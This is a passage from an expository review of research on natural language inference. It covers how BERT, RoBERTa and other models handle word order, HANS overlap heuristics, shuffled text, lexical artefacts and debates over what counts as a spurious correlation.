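- "The senators were helped by the managers" does not entail "The senators helped the managers".

Because the nouns are interchangeable, a bag-of-words model can't tell these two kinds of pair apart. If it answers "entailment" for 90% of one kind, it will do so for about 90% of the other, so its accuracies on the two kinds will add up to roughly 100%. The same reasoning applies to the pairs with conjunctions or prepositional phrases. BERT's average accuracies add up to 101% for passives, but to 128% for conjunctions and 141% for prepositional phrases. So it seems to have ignored word order in the passives, but not in the other two constructions.

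### Missing syntax or unused syntax

Gupta and colleagues cited two papers for their claim about spurious correlations. The second, *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020), tested two explanations for BERT's failure on HANS.

According to the representational inadequacy hypothesis, pretraining doesn't give BERT the syntactic information it needs. According to the missed connection hypothesis, BERT has this information but doesn't use it for inference, because too few MNLI examples show that it matters.

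The hypotheses predict different results when researchers add examples of one construction to the training data. If BERT lacks the syntax, it will need many examples of each construction, and training on one will help little with the others. If it has the syntax but doesn't use it, a few examples of a single construction could improve its performance on several.

Min and colleagues made their examples by transforming sentences from MNLI. Inversion swaps the subject and object, so "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" becomes "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". Passivisation turns a sentence into the passive, either keeping its meaning or reversing who does what to whom. For each transformation, they made sets of 101, 405 and 1,215 pairs and added one set at a time to the MNLI training data, which they report as 297,000 pairs. The largest set increased the training data by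 about 0.4%.

They also compared two ways of forming the pairs. One kept the original MNLI premise and transformed only the hypothesis. The other discarded the premise and paired the original hypothesis with its own transformed version. Inverted pairs of the second kind have nearly the same words in both sentences and are labeled "neutral", so only word order can explain why the first sentence doesn't entail the second.

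These pairs worked best by far. Adding 1,215 of them raised average accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs of HANS from 28% to 73%. When Min and colleagues kept the original premises, the same number of inverted hypotheses raised it only to 44%. This may be because the model needs examples where only word order can explain the label. When the premise also uses different words, the model can attribute the label to those instead.

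Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84% in both cases. Some of the added labels were wrong, because swapping the subject and object doesn't always change whether a sentence follows; for example, if the buyer met the seller, the seller also met the buyer.

### How far the improvement spread

The improvement extended to constructions that weren't in the added data. The table compares BERT's accuracy (in %) after normal training and after adding the 1,215 most effective pairs. The swapped sentences have no entailed counterpart in HANS.

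| Construction | Not entailed, before | Not entailed, after | Entailed, before | Entailed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 19 | 100 | – | – |
| Prepositional phrase | 41 | 89 | 100 | 86 |
| Relative clause | 33 | 83 | 99 | 89 |
| Conjunction | 45 | 81 | 83 | 66 |
| Passive | 1 | 13 | 100 | 67 |

Even 405 examples were enough for a perfect score on the swapped sentences, and increasing the number to 1,215 made little consistent difference elsewhere. This fits the missed connection hypothesis, because BERT probably couldn't have learned the syntax of relative clauses from a few hundred sentences with the subject and object swapped.

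The last two columns show that the model became less accurate on entailed pairs, where the overlap rule gives the right answer. On entailed overlap pairs, accuracy fell from 96% to 77%, so part of the improvement came from predicting non-entailment more often. Accuracy averaged over the entailed and non-entailed overlap pairs rose from 62% to 75%. On HANS as a whole, it rose only from 57% to 62%, because accuracy on the non-entailed subsequence and constituent pairs remained very low (23% and 18%).

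But the model did more than change its preferred answer. The sum of the two accuracies rose from 141% to 175% for prepositional phrases and from 128% to 147% for conjunctions. The added examples evidently led BERT to use word order more effectively in these constructions.

Passives are the exception, and adding passive examples didn't help either. Min and colleagues suggest that the representational inadequacy hypothesis may be right here, meaning that BERT doesn't learn enough about the passive in pretraining. After training on inverted sentences, the two accuracies for passives add up to only 80%, which is worse than a bag-of-words model would do. This is possibly because BERT had partly learned another shortcut, which is to reject a hypothesis whose nouns come in a different order from those in the premise. That shortcut is often right for active sentences but gives the wrong answer on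 both kinds of pair when the premise is passive.

This kind of shortcut can't explain the results for conjunctions and relative clauses, because the nouns in their non-entailed hypotheses appear in the same order as in the premise.

Another added set, which mixed inversion and passivisation, gave a better balance. Its 405-example version brought accuracy to 64% on non-entailed overlap pairs and kept it at 92% on entailed ones. The average is 78%, slightly above the 75% from inversion alone.

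### Shuffled pairs with random labels

One of Min and colleagues' control conditions closely resembles the experiments on scrambled text. They took premises and hypotheses from MNLI, shuffled the words of both and gave each pair a random label. They aimed to teach BERT that ignoring word order makes inferences unreliable.

These added examples had no clear effect. Accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs was 26%, 19% and 35% with the small, medium and large sets, compared with 28% without any additions. Each figure is an average over only five training runs, and runs vary so much that such an average can easily be off by 5 points or more, so the differences are probably mostly chance. Accuracy on the subsequence and constituent pairs hardly changed.

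A shuffled pair with a random label shows only that the label of a scrambled sentence is unpredictable. BERT can learn this without changing how it treats normal text, which it can easily distinguish from scrambled text. In an inverted pair, both sentences are well formed and the label depends on who does what to whom, so the pair contradicts the overlap rule in the kind of text where BERT normally applies it.

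The small number of shuffled pairs may be another reason for the result. Al-Negheimish and colleagues improved accuracy on HANS by training BERT to reject scrambled text, but they added a scrambled example for every normal one. Still, 1,215 inverted pairs had a large effect and the same number of shuffled pairs did not, so the content of the examples matters more here than their number.

Min and colleagues' study therefore supports a somewhat different explanation from the one Gupta and colleagues cited it for. It points to a shortage of examples in which word order decides the label, rather than to words that give the label away. Nie and colleagues' results had already suggested such a shortage in SNLI's validation data.

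This shortage helps explain why shuffling costs so little, but not whether the evidence behind the remaining accuracy is spurious.

### Partial overlap

Most MNLI and SNLI pairs have some words in common without overlapping completely, so a rule based on the degree of overlap could apply much more widely than the strict one. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, measured overlap as

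overlap = number of hypothesis words also in the premise / number of words in the hypothesis

They trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and tested them on SNLI pairs with different degrees of overlap. Some of the accuracies (in %) were:

| Overlap | BERT, entailed | BERT, not entailed | RoBERTa, entailed | RoBERTa, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 99.7 | 13.3 | 99.7 | 17.6 |
| 80% to just under 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 | 95.9 | 92.7 |
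| 40% to just under 60% | 74.2 | 91.9 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| Above 0 but under 20% | 55.5 | 96.7 | 68.6 | 96.0 |
| None | 61.6 | 95.2 | 77.2 | 93.6 |

The strong preference for entailment appears only when the overlap is complete. A single new word often changes the prediction. In one SNLI pair, the premise describes two men in wheelchairs reaching for a basketball, and the hypothesis replaces "men" with "women". BERT correctly labels 83% of the non-entailed pairs in this range, though it would get most pairs like this wrong if it only counted shared words. The contrast between "men" and "women" is a good reason to reject the hypothesis, and it doesn't depend on word order.

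Both models also tend to reject entailed hypotheses that share few words with the premise. Rajaee and colleagues call this the reverse bias and consider it a spurious correlation too, but that is less clear than it is for complete overlap. One of their examples has a premise about young people playing poker at a table and a hypothesis about "youthful human beings" around "a flat surface" with a card game. To recognise the entailment, a model has to match almost every word with a paraphrase. A model that does this imperfectly would also tend to reject such hypotheses, even if it had no rule about overlap.

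Overlap also predicts labels in newer datasets. *SEA-NLI* tests a rule that predicts entailment for the pairs with the most overlap, contradiction for those in the middle and neutral for those with the least. On the unfiltered data, its F1 score (a measure that combines false alarms and missed cases) was 56.95%. Filtering lowered it to 39.66% on the dataset's hard portion. The degree of overlap could therefore contribute noticeably to a model's accuracy, even though complete overlap can't.

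Rajaee and colleagues also looked for where the bias towards entailment comes from. They first tested BERT without fine-tuning, by having it fill in "yes", "maybe" or "no" between the premise and the hypothesis. It scored 57.5% on the entailed half of HANS and 53.1% on the non-entailed half. After fine-tuning on a few dozen MNLI examples, it scored 98.3% and 3.3%.

They conclude that the bias comes from fine-tuning and not from pretraining. The evidence is suggestive, though a model that is close to guessing can't show much bias. The speed of the change is more surprising. At the rate McCoy and colleagues found, a few dozen MNLI examples would probably include no more than one or two pairs with complete overlap, and BERT can hardly have learned the rule from those. It may have learned something more general, such as that similar sentences tend to entail each other, and then applied this to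 HANS, where the two sentences are always similar.

Difficult examples other than counterexamples also seem to discourage the rule. Further fine-tuning on 66,000 difficult MNLI examples raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS from 29.3% to 55.9%. When Rajaee and colleagues left out all 782 non-entailed pairs with complete overlap, accuracy still reached 50.3%.

### Results on HANS since 2025

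BERT still fails on HANS after ordinary fine-tuning. In *UNMASK* (2026), it scored 84.6% on matched MNLI and 52.4% on HANS, with only 9.5% on the non-entailed overlap pairs. That last score has a standard deviation of almost 10 points, so results still vary between training runs. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, also got 52% on HANS, averaged over ten runs. Their BERT models predicted entailment for 94.7% of HANS examples, although only half have that label.

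Better pretraining helps somewhat. In Rajaee and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa scored 48.2% on the non-entailed half of HANS, compared with 29.3% for BERT. Large language models do much better, even without fine-tuning on MNLI. GPT-4o, now an older model, scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI when Min, Yang and Wein prompted it for the label.

They also gave GPT-4o a diagram-like representation of each sentence's meaning along with the text. Its HANS score rose to 87%, but its MNLI score fell to 75%. The representations exaggerated small differences between the sentences, so the model rejected more hypotheses in general. This looks like an improvement on HANS because the typical mistake there is to accept too many.

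## Explanations that need no spurious correlation

A model could also do well on scrambled text without using spurious cues. The words of two sentences may be sound evidence of how their meanings are related, whatever order they come in. Word order may also be redundant in most sentences, because the words usually fit together in only one sensible way. Or a model might work out the original order from the words and then interpret the sentence as usual. More than one of these explanations could be true, and a model could still rely on artefacts for some of its answers.

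### When a word counts as legitimate evidence

Few people would call it spurious for a model to use the fact that a dog is an animal, but researchers disagree about which cues are spurious.

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest position, treating every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious. They call a task a "competency problem" if no single word is correlated with the label, and they argue that tests of language understanding should be competency problems because meaning comes from how words combine. In film reviews, "amazing" usually goes with praise, but a competent reader still checks for negation or sarcasm. Gardner and colleagues accept that this correlation is useful for sorting reviews. They object to it in tests of whether a model understands language, because the model can use it to score well without combining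 words.

To find words that break this rule, they compare the share of a word's occurrences that have a given label, *p̂*, with the expected share, *p*₀:

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n*)

Here *n* is how often the word occurs. Suppose a word occurs in 1,000 hypotheses, and 600 of them are contradictions. The expected share is a third, so

*z* = (0.600 − 0.333) / √(0.333 × 0.667 / 1,000) ≈ 17.9

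The observed share is almost 18 standard errors above the expected one, so chance is not a serious explanation.

The *z* statistic takes account of how common a word is, unlike PMI. In Proebsting and Poliak's sample of SNLI, "sleeping" and "multiple" have nearly the same PMI with the labels they are most associated with, but "sleeping" is much more common, so its *z* is about 45, compared with about 6 for "multiple".

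For very common words, though, a tiny imbalance is enough to be statistically significant. Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI with a correction for running so many tests, which puts the threshold at a *z* of about 5. A word that occurs 10,000 times passes it if 35.7% of its occurrences have the same label, instead of 33.3%. The words with the highest *z* for the neutral label are "for" and "to". A correlation with a high *z* is real but may still be almost useless for predicting labels. Many weak cues can add up, though, as they do in a Naive Bayes classifier.

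Gardner and colleagues also looked for an effect on models by giving single-word inputs to a fine-tuned SNLI model based on ALBERT, a relative of BERT. Compared with the 50 words with the lowest *z* for a label, the 50 with the highest raised the predicted probability of that label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. They warn that the model may treat words differently in a real sentence. It is also reasonable for a model that sees only one word to favour the label that word usually appears with.

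### Correlation without bias

Eisenstein shows that single words can predict a label even if nobody wrote the data in a biased way. His example is a toy grammar for reviews, in which each sentence combines a subject, a verb such as "is" or "isn't", and an adjective.

Suppose there are equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and a tenth of each use negation, as in "the pizza isn't disappointing" and "the pizza isn't great". "Isn't" is equally common in both groups, so it doesn't indicate the sentiment. But nine out of ten reviews with a positive adjective are positive. For both the verb and the adjective to be uninformative, half of all reviewers would have to use negation. Real language doesn't have this balance, and a larger grammar would need many more such coincidences to make every word uninformative.

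A word can also be relevant without being correlated with the label. In the perfectly balanced version of the toy data, neither "isn't" nor "great" predicts the sentiment on its own, but changing either one reverses it.

Eisenstein suggests a more useful distinction between how often people write about or praise something, which varies from one source of text to another, and what words mean, which is much more stable. A correlation between pizza and praise may disappear in another set of reviews, but "delicious" will rarely become a criticism. The link between "cat" and contradiction in SNLI is similarly fragile, while the relation between "dog" and "animal" should hold in almost any English text.

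Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make a related distinction with two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question.

They define a feature's spuriousness as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency. A director's name in a film review has a low probability of both necessity and sufficiency, so a model should ignore it. Negation in NLI, by contrast, can be necessary but not sufficient. In one of their examples, the premise describes a differential that compounds to a hefty sum, and the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow." Choosing the right label requires knowing whether "not" is there, so a good model has to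 use the word together with the rest of the pair.

Joshi and colleagues treat word overlap the same way. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor" but not "The teacher paid the doctor". Overlap is therefore part of the evidence for entailment, even though HANS contains thousands of pairs where it isn't enough to establish entailment.

This doesn't rule out that a model relies on artefacts. By the same test, "sleeping" is often necessary, because replacing it in "The man is sleeping" can easily change the label. Yet a classifier that predicts contradiction from this word alone is using a shortcut. The problem, as Joshi and colleagues also say, is that such a model relies on one necessary feature and ignores the others.

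### Why balancing the words doesn't settle it

If correlations between single words and labels were the whole problem, researchers could remove them from the training data and see what a model still learned. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that this can't work in general. They give a training set of four short reviews:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
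| not bad | positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model could learn what "not" means from these reviews, but it could also memorise the four word pairs. If it has memorised that "very good" is positive, it will get "not very good" wrong.

Balancing the pairs as well would mean adding every review again with the opposite label, which would leave nothing to learn. The same holds for longer combinations. Schwartz and Stanovsky conclude that too little balancing leaves spurious correlations in the data, while too much makes the task unlearnable. They leave open whether an intermediate amount would avoid both problems.

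In NLI, a pair of words can be the evidence a model should use. If a dataset balanced such pairs across labels, "dog" in the premise and "animal" in the hypothesis would be no better a sign of entailment than of contradiction. Gardner and colleagues' rule, the strictest definition in this debate, doesn't require this balance because they apply it to one word at a time. The rule therefore doesn't automatically count evidence from combining the two sentences as spurious. That evidence accounts for more than 20 points of accuracy on MNLI.

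Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tried balancing in practice. They gave each training example a weight, chosen so that every word occurring at least 100 times would go equally often with each label. They then measured how far words, and a sample of 200 pairs of neighbouring words, still deviated from the overall distribution of labels. The average deviations, in percentage points, were:

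| Dataset | Single words, before | Single words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 5.7 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 12.2 |
| QNLI | 4.2 | 1.2 | 13.4 | 17.3 |
| QQP | 15.4 | 4.7 | 21.5 | 22.4 |
| MNLI | 2.2 | 8.4 | not measured | not measured |

Balancing the words made the word pairs less balanced in all three datasets where it worked. This may be because balancing gives a few examples very large weights. In SNLI, for example, "nobody" occurs in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other examples. To balance it, each of those 13 has to count on average about 360 times as much as each contradiction. Any word pair in one of those 13 will then seem strongly associated with that example's label.

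Serrano and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa large on the reweighted data, and its validation accuracy changed by only about a point. On SNLI, the model still did better when telltale words came with their usual label than when they came with another. The difference was far too consistent to be chance, but it may have more than one cause. Serrano and colleagues point out that some of the examples with unusual labels may be of poor quality. "Favorite", for instance, almost always signals a neutral hypothesis, because a photo rarely reveals what someone likes best, so an example that pairs the word with another label may be a poor one.

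The reweighting failed on MNLI, apparently because there was little to correct. Before reweighting, MNLI's words deviated from an even split by only 2.2 points on average, less than half as much as SNLI's. This average counts rare and common words equally, and it doesn't rule out stronger cues such as "never". Still, the small deviation is further evidence that single words explain less of the success on MNLI than on SNLI.

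### What legitimate word evidence can explain

Valid evidence in the words themselves can explain why a model learns so much from shuffled training text, and why RoBERTa reaches about 81% on MNLI without ever being given the original word order. It also fits RoBERTa's poor results without pretraining, because pretraining supplies much of the knowledge of how words are related.

This explanation can't account for why hypothesis-only classifiers do so well, since they see only the hypothesis and can't use its relation to the premise. It also doesn't explain why a normally trained RoBERTa often changes a correct answer when the words are reordered.

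The mistakes on HANS look like another problem, but they may exaggerate how badly models handle shared words in ordinary text. Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with MNLI pairs in which the premise contains more than 80% of the hypothesis's words. On the non-entailed pairs, the accuracies (in %) were:

| Model | HANS | High-overlap MNLI pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 12.9 | 82.5 |
| RoBERTa large | 56.2 | 93.6 |

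They attribute the gap to constructions that are common in HANS but rare in MNLI, such as passives and adverbs like "probably". That is probably right, but the comparison isn't quite even, because the overlap in HANS is complete while many of the MNLI pairs must contain a new word. Rajaee and colleagues found that even one new word often changes the prediction. These MNLI pairs therefore show that models use differences in wording well, but little about how models treat the same words arranged differently.

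Shuffling is a poor test of whether a model uses words legitimately. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* describes two better kinds of test. An invariance test changes something that shouldn't affect the label, and a sensitivity test makes a minimal change that should reverse it. Shuffling does neither, because it keeps the same words but destroys the sentence they formed, leaving no agreed correct label.

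### How often word order is redundant

Word order may also matter little because the words usually have only one plausible arrangement, so a reader needs the order only when the sentence isn't the expected one. Whitammer and colleagues open their study with two sentences made up of the same words, "The scared mouse chased the hungry cat" and "The hungry cat chased the scared mouse". Anyone given these words in random order would guess the second.

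To measure this on ordinary text, they took 50-token passages from a collection like the one used to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They kept the beginning of each passage in order but treated the order of the last few tokens as unknown. Seven tokens can be arranged in 5,040 ways. GPT-2 assigned the true order the highest probability in 83% of cases. When it weighted all the orders by their likelihood, it predicted the next token correctly 36.3% of the time, compared with 38.1% when given the true order. Weighting every order equally reduced its accuracy to 14.3%.

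Most of the information in the word order could therefore be inferred from the words, the earlier text and a knowledge of English. Inferring it was relatively easy here because GPT-2 had 43 tokens of ordered context and only seven to arrange. A classifier tested on an MNLI premise has about 22 shuffled words and no ordered text before them.

Whole sentences gave weaker results. Whitammer and colleagues searched for the most likely order of the words in 250 Wikipedia sentences without punctuation and asked three people to compare the results with the originals. For sentences of fewer than 20 words, they judged the meaning similar or identical in more than half of the comparisons. The proportion dropped sharply for longer sentences. In one case, a sentence about an essay by Mao that furthered Marx and Lenin's thesis became one about an essay by Marx and Lenin that furthered Mao's thesis.

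These ratings support a weaker claim than Whitammer and colleagues' conclusion that rearranging a sentence rarely changes its information substantially, since a good share of the short sentences didn't keep their meaning. Some of these failures may come from the search rather than from real ambiguity, because a low rating could also mean that the new sentence was unreadable.

How redundant word order is also depends on the task. Ravishankar and colleagues looked at RoBERTa models that others had pretrained on normal text or on text with shuffled words. They fine-tuned them on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, and on WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about pronouns. Some of their scores were:

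| Task | What the model decides | Normal pretraining | Shuffled pretraining | No position embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | which cause or effect is more plausible | 61.6 | 59.7 | 55.6 |
| BoolQ | the answer to a yes/no question | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| CommitmentBank | whether a speaker is committed to an embedded claim | 87.4 | 82.5 | 75.0 |
| ReCoRD | which name fills a gap in a text | 73.5 | 61.1 | 23.8 |
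| WinoGrande | whom or what a pronoun refers to | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.7 |

Pretraining on shuffled text lowered scores by an average of 1.75 points on COPA and one other task, and by 8.1 points on the remaining tasks. The pronoun puzzles show why some tasks depend more on word order. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", either man could have explained the theory or failed to convince the other, so the reader has to know who explained the theory to whom. Two of the tasks with the largest losses, ReCoRD and WinoGrande, had also been filtered to remove easy cues.

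Redundancy explains why accuracy on MNLI drops only a few points when a model is both trained and tested on shuffled text. It also explains why the same kind of model can fail on HANS, where the nouns are interchangeable and the redundancy is gone.

But redundancy in the text doesn't mean every model can do without word order, and it can't explain why a normally trained model loses much more accuracy on scrambled test sentences than BoW-BERT does.

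### Restoring the order before the test

A model that recovered the original word order could treat scrambled text almost like normal text. Whitammer and colleagues tested how well this would work by recovering the order outside the model. Their method, inference by iterative shuffling (IBIS), starts with the words in random order. It cuts the sentence in three to five places, rearranges the pieces, and uses GPT-2 to score how likely the result is. If the result is more likely than the current best order, it becomes the new starting point. The search stops after many attempts without an improvement.

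They fine-tuned BERT base on normal text and tested it on normal sentences, shuffled sentences, and shuffled sentences that IBIS had put back in order. For tasks with two sentences, IBIS ordered each sentence separately. The table gives averages over 32 training runs. All figures are accuracies in %, except those for CoLA, which use a scale where 0 is no better than guessing.

| Task | Normal | Shuffled | Order restored |
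|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | 83.7 | 65.5 | 79.4 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 84.1 | 65.4 | 79.8 |
| QNLI | 90.7 | 74.8 | 86.4 |
| RTE | 64.8 | 56.5 | 64.8 |
| QQP | 87.3 | 72.3 | 84.4 |
| SST-2 | 91.9 | 80.7 | 86.0 |
| CoLA | 58.2 | 0.4 | 39.2 |

On matched MNLI, shuffling lowers accuracy by 18.2 points, and restoring the order recovers 13.9 points, or about three quarters of the loss. The score on CoLA is lower, perhaps because searching for the most likely order repairs the ungrammatical sentences that the model is supposed to recognise.

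The MNLI scores on restored text are almost the same as those of Hessel and Schofield's BoW-BERT, which learned to use shuffled words directly. The two experiments used different parts of MNLI, but both suggest that a BERT-sized model can reach about 80% with no information about the original word order. Having that order adds roughly four points.

Shuffling and restoring a text keep exactly the same words, so an artefact such as "never" appears in the original, shuffled and restored versions. If BERT relied only on such cues, its accuracy would be the same on all three. The 13.9-point gain must therefore come from the arrangement of the words. Some of it may arise because BERT handles familiar-looking text better, but a normally trained model clearly uses more than a list of giveaway words.

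However, this result is evidence against the idea that BERT recovers the order by itself. If it did, restoring the order beforehand would make little difference, but BERT's accuracy is 14 points lower on shuffled pairs than on the same words in a likely order. Any recovery inside the model is therefore far from complete.

### Signs of partial recovery

Sinha and colleagues tested their suspicion that models partly reconstruct permuted sentences from each word's usual neighbours, such as the article before a noun. They labelled every word in the training data with its part of speech, from a set of 17. For each word, they recorded which parts of speech most often occur close to it. They then checked how well the neighbours of each word in a test sentence matched this record:

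match for a word = number of the *k* most common neighbouring parts of speech shared by the test sentence and the training data / *k*

They averaged this over the sentence and divided each permuted sentence's score by the original's. A ratio near 1 means the permutation has placed words next to the usual kinds of neighbours, even if the particular words are different.

The transformers RoBERTa, BART and DistilBERT gave the correct label more often when the ratio was higher. Sinha and colleagues take this as support for their suspicion. For InferSent and two other older models, the percentage stayed the same or fell as the ratio rose.

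This is weak evidence of recovery. A permutation with a high ratio looks more like normal English, and the model may do better on input that resembles its training data. A model that could reconstruct the sentence from the words alone would give the same answer for every permutation, however badly the neighbours matched. The older models accepted many permutations without showing this pattern, so a model can accept scrambled text without recovering the original order.

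### Pretraining on shuffled text

If the models succeeded mainly through recovery, they would need to have learned a good deal about normal word order. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* tests how much this learning matters by removing normal word order from pretraining. The researchers shuffled the words of every sentence in a large collection of books and Wikipedia articles, pretrained RoBERTa on the result, and then fine-tuned it on the usual tasks.

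Ravishankar and colleagues calculated that this model scored only 3.3 points lower across the GLUE tasks than one pretrained on normal text. They left out CoLA because its results varied too much between runs. The model without position embeddings scored 18.6 points lower. According to the paper, the tasks may not require word order, or the model may learn what it needs about word order during fine-tuning. In both cases, the model's success depends mostly on information about which words tend to occur together.

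This makes recovery less plausible as the main explanation, since a model pretrained without any ordinary English sentences still does almost as well. But the model could have learned a fair amount about English word order from MNLI's nearly 393,000 training pairs.

Ravishankar and colleagues replied that the shuffled pretraining hadn't removed all information about order. They trained a simple classifier to tell which of two words came first in a normal sentence, using each model's internal representations of the words. With 10,000 training examples, the classifier was right 80.4% of the time for the normally pretrained model, 71.8% for the one pretrained on shuffled text and 50.2% (about chance) for the one without position embeddings.

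The shuffling method is part of the reason. RoBERTa splits less common words into pieces, but the researchers shuffled whole words before this step. If the model splits "shuffling" into "shuff" and "ling", the second piece still follows the first in every shuffled sentence, so the model can learn that neighbouring positions belong together. In short sentences, some words also stay next to their original neighbours by chance.

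Ravishankar and colleagues then trained small models on text shuffled after it was split into pieces, and found that a little information about order remained. They traced it to sentence length. Short and long sentences tend to contain different words, so a word's position still helps predict which words appear there. The effect disappeared when they filled the sentences with words drawn at random from the whole collection, and returned when they drew the words for short and long sentences from different lists.

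So shuffled pretraining is not a clean test of learning without word order, and 3.3 points may underestimate what normal order contributes. But the information that survived is mostly about positions and neighbours, which helps a model learn to use word order once it sees normal sentences in fine-tuning. Knowing that two pieces belong next to each other wouldn't tell the model whether the judge or the lawyer made the call. The classifier's 71.8% also came from normal sentences, where each word's position was part of the input, so it doesn't show that the model could put scrambled words back in order.

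### Why people find scrambled text harder

Poor human performance on permuted text is the main difficulty for both the redundancy and recovery explanations. If the words usually determine the order, people should be able to rebuild the sentence and label it, since their English is at least as good as BERT's. Yet neither of Sinha and colleagues' two experts labelled more than 60% of the permuted pairs correctly.

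One answer is that scrambled text still contains the information, but people can't easily extract it. To order the words of 2,416 newspaper sentences averaging 23 words, IBIS had GPT-2 score about 67 million strings, or about 28,000 per sentence, far more than a reader could try. Ravishankar and colleagues also cite a study by Mollica and colleagues (2020) of the brain's response to scrambled sentences. The response was about as strong as for normal sentences when related words stayed near each other, but fell to the level for lists of unconnected words when related words were far apart. The permutations in the NLI tests moved every word, so they were probably close to the worst case for a human reader.

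This answer supports the claim that word order is redundant, but makes it less plausible that the model recovers the original order. BERT processes the sentence once, so it cannot try thousands of arrangements. It also scores lower on shuffled text than on restored text, which suggests that it does nothing equivalent.

Another possible explanation is that the models, unlike the people, had practice at this task. A classifier sees hundreds of thousands of labelled MNLI pairs before the test, while the experts got no examples with answers. From those pairs, the classifier learns both how to judge the relation between two sentences and how crowdworkers tend to write. The human scores don't show how much each contributes to its success on scrambled text, so they neither confirm nor rule out the spurious-correlation explanation.

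A better comparison would give people the sentences that IBIS has put back in order, so that they see the same words as in the scrambled version but don't have to rebuild the sentence themselves. If careful readers also reached about 80% on these pairs, then a person could use most of the evidence that BERT gets from MNLI's words. If they did much worse, artefacts would be a more likely source of BERT's advantage.

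## Which evidence normally trained models rely on

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether models that receive both sentences still rely on cues in the hypothesis. They evaluated three such models separately on Easy examples, which fastText had classified correctly from the hypothesis alone, and Hard examples, which it had misclassified. One of the models, DAM, ignores word order and is called DA in the HANS results. Another, DIIN, was the strongest of the three.

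| Model | SNLI, Easy (%) | SNLI, Hard (%) | MNLI matched, Easy (%) | MNLI matched, Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 92.4 | 69.4 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 92.6 | 71.3 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 93.4 | 72.7 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

DIIN's accuracy is 21 percentage points lower on the Hard part of SNLI than on the Easy part, and 23.5 points lower on MNLI. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on artefacts and owe most of their success to Easy examples. The second conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because Easy examples make up 67% of the SNLI test set and about 72% of DIIN's correct answers on it.

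The Hard scores are also evidence that the models use the premise. FastText got all of these examples wrong, so a model that followed only the same cues would score 0%, and one that guessed would score about 33%. DIIN scored 72.7% and 64.1%.

A stronger hypothesis-only classifier would get some Hard examples right, but probably not many. The best so far, Saxon and colleagues' RoBERTa large, scored 71.6% on SNLI. If it got 90% of the Easy examples right, it got only about 34% of the Hard ones right.

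DAM's results are the most relevant to scrambled text because it can't detect word order. It still scores 69.4% on the Hard part of SNLI, only about 3 points below DIIN. Much of the evidence for solving Hard examples must therefore come from comparing the words of the two sentences, and shuffling preserves that evidence. The gap between DAM and DIIN is larger on MNLI, at about 8 points.

### Are Easy examples just easier?

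The difference between Easy and Hard doesn't have to come from artefacts. If the premise is about a man playing football and the hypothesis is that he is sleeping, the pair is Easy because of the word "sleeping", but it is also an obvious contradiction to anyone who reads both sentences. Examples with wrong or disputed labels are also more likely to end up in the Hard part.

Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, provide some evidence for this, although they interpret it differently. They fine-tuned RoBERTa large on only 16 examples per label, using a template that turns each premise and hypothesis into a fill-in-the-blank sentence. They split the SNLI test set into examples that most of their hypothesis-only models had solved, which they treat as having hypothesis cues, and the rest. The fine-tuned model scored 82.2% on the examples with cues and 67.1%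 on the others, and they conclude that it exploits the cues.

But 48 training examples can hardly teach a model that "cat" or "sleeping" signals a contradiction. A gap of 15 points after so little training suggests that the examples with cues are easier even for a model that hasn't learned the cues. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because a few cues, such as the link between negation and contradiction, may be simple enough to learn from a handful of examples.

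Their gap on MNLI is twice as large, at 31 points, but it is hard to trust because the split depends on classifiers that supposedly scored 90.1% from the hypothesis alone. Other researchers got about 60% with similar models.

Kavumba and colleagues also used scrambled text to look for superficial cues in COPA, a task about plausible causes and effects. When they shuffled the words of the answer choices, RoBERTa still chose correctly 78% of the time, against 50% for guessing, which they took as a sign of superficial cues. In their example, someone has cancelled a party, and one answer is that she was certain she had the flu. A reader could still connect "flu" and "certain" with a cancelled party after shuffling. Their conclusion depends on assuming that evidence is superficial if it doesn't rely on word order, which is the point in dispute.

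### Rewriting the premise

A more direct test keeps the hypothesis and changes the premise. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) rewrote premises by hand so that the correct label changed. For example, the SNLI hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts its original premise, in which a girl is walking an ox in a green field. In the new premise, she sits on the ox in the middle of the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows.

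They chose test examples that were likely to contain artefacts, namely those that either a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple fastText model given both sentences had labelled correctly. They then edited 50 SNLI examples for each of the six possible changes of label.

One of the two researchers wrote the edits, and the other labelled the new pairs without seeing the intended label. They report their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

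κ = (*p* − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

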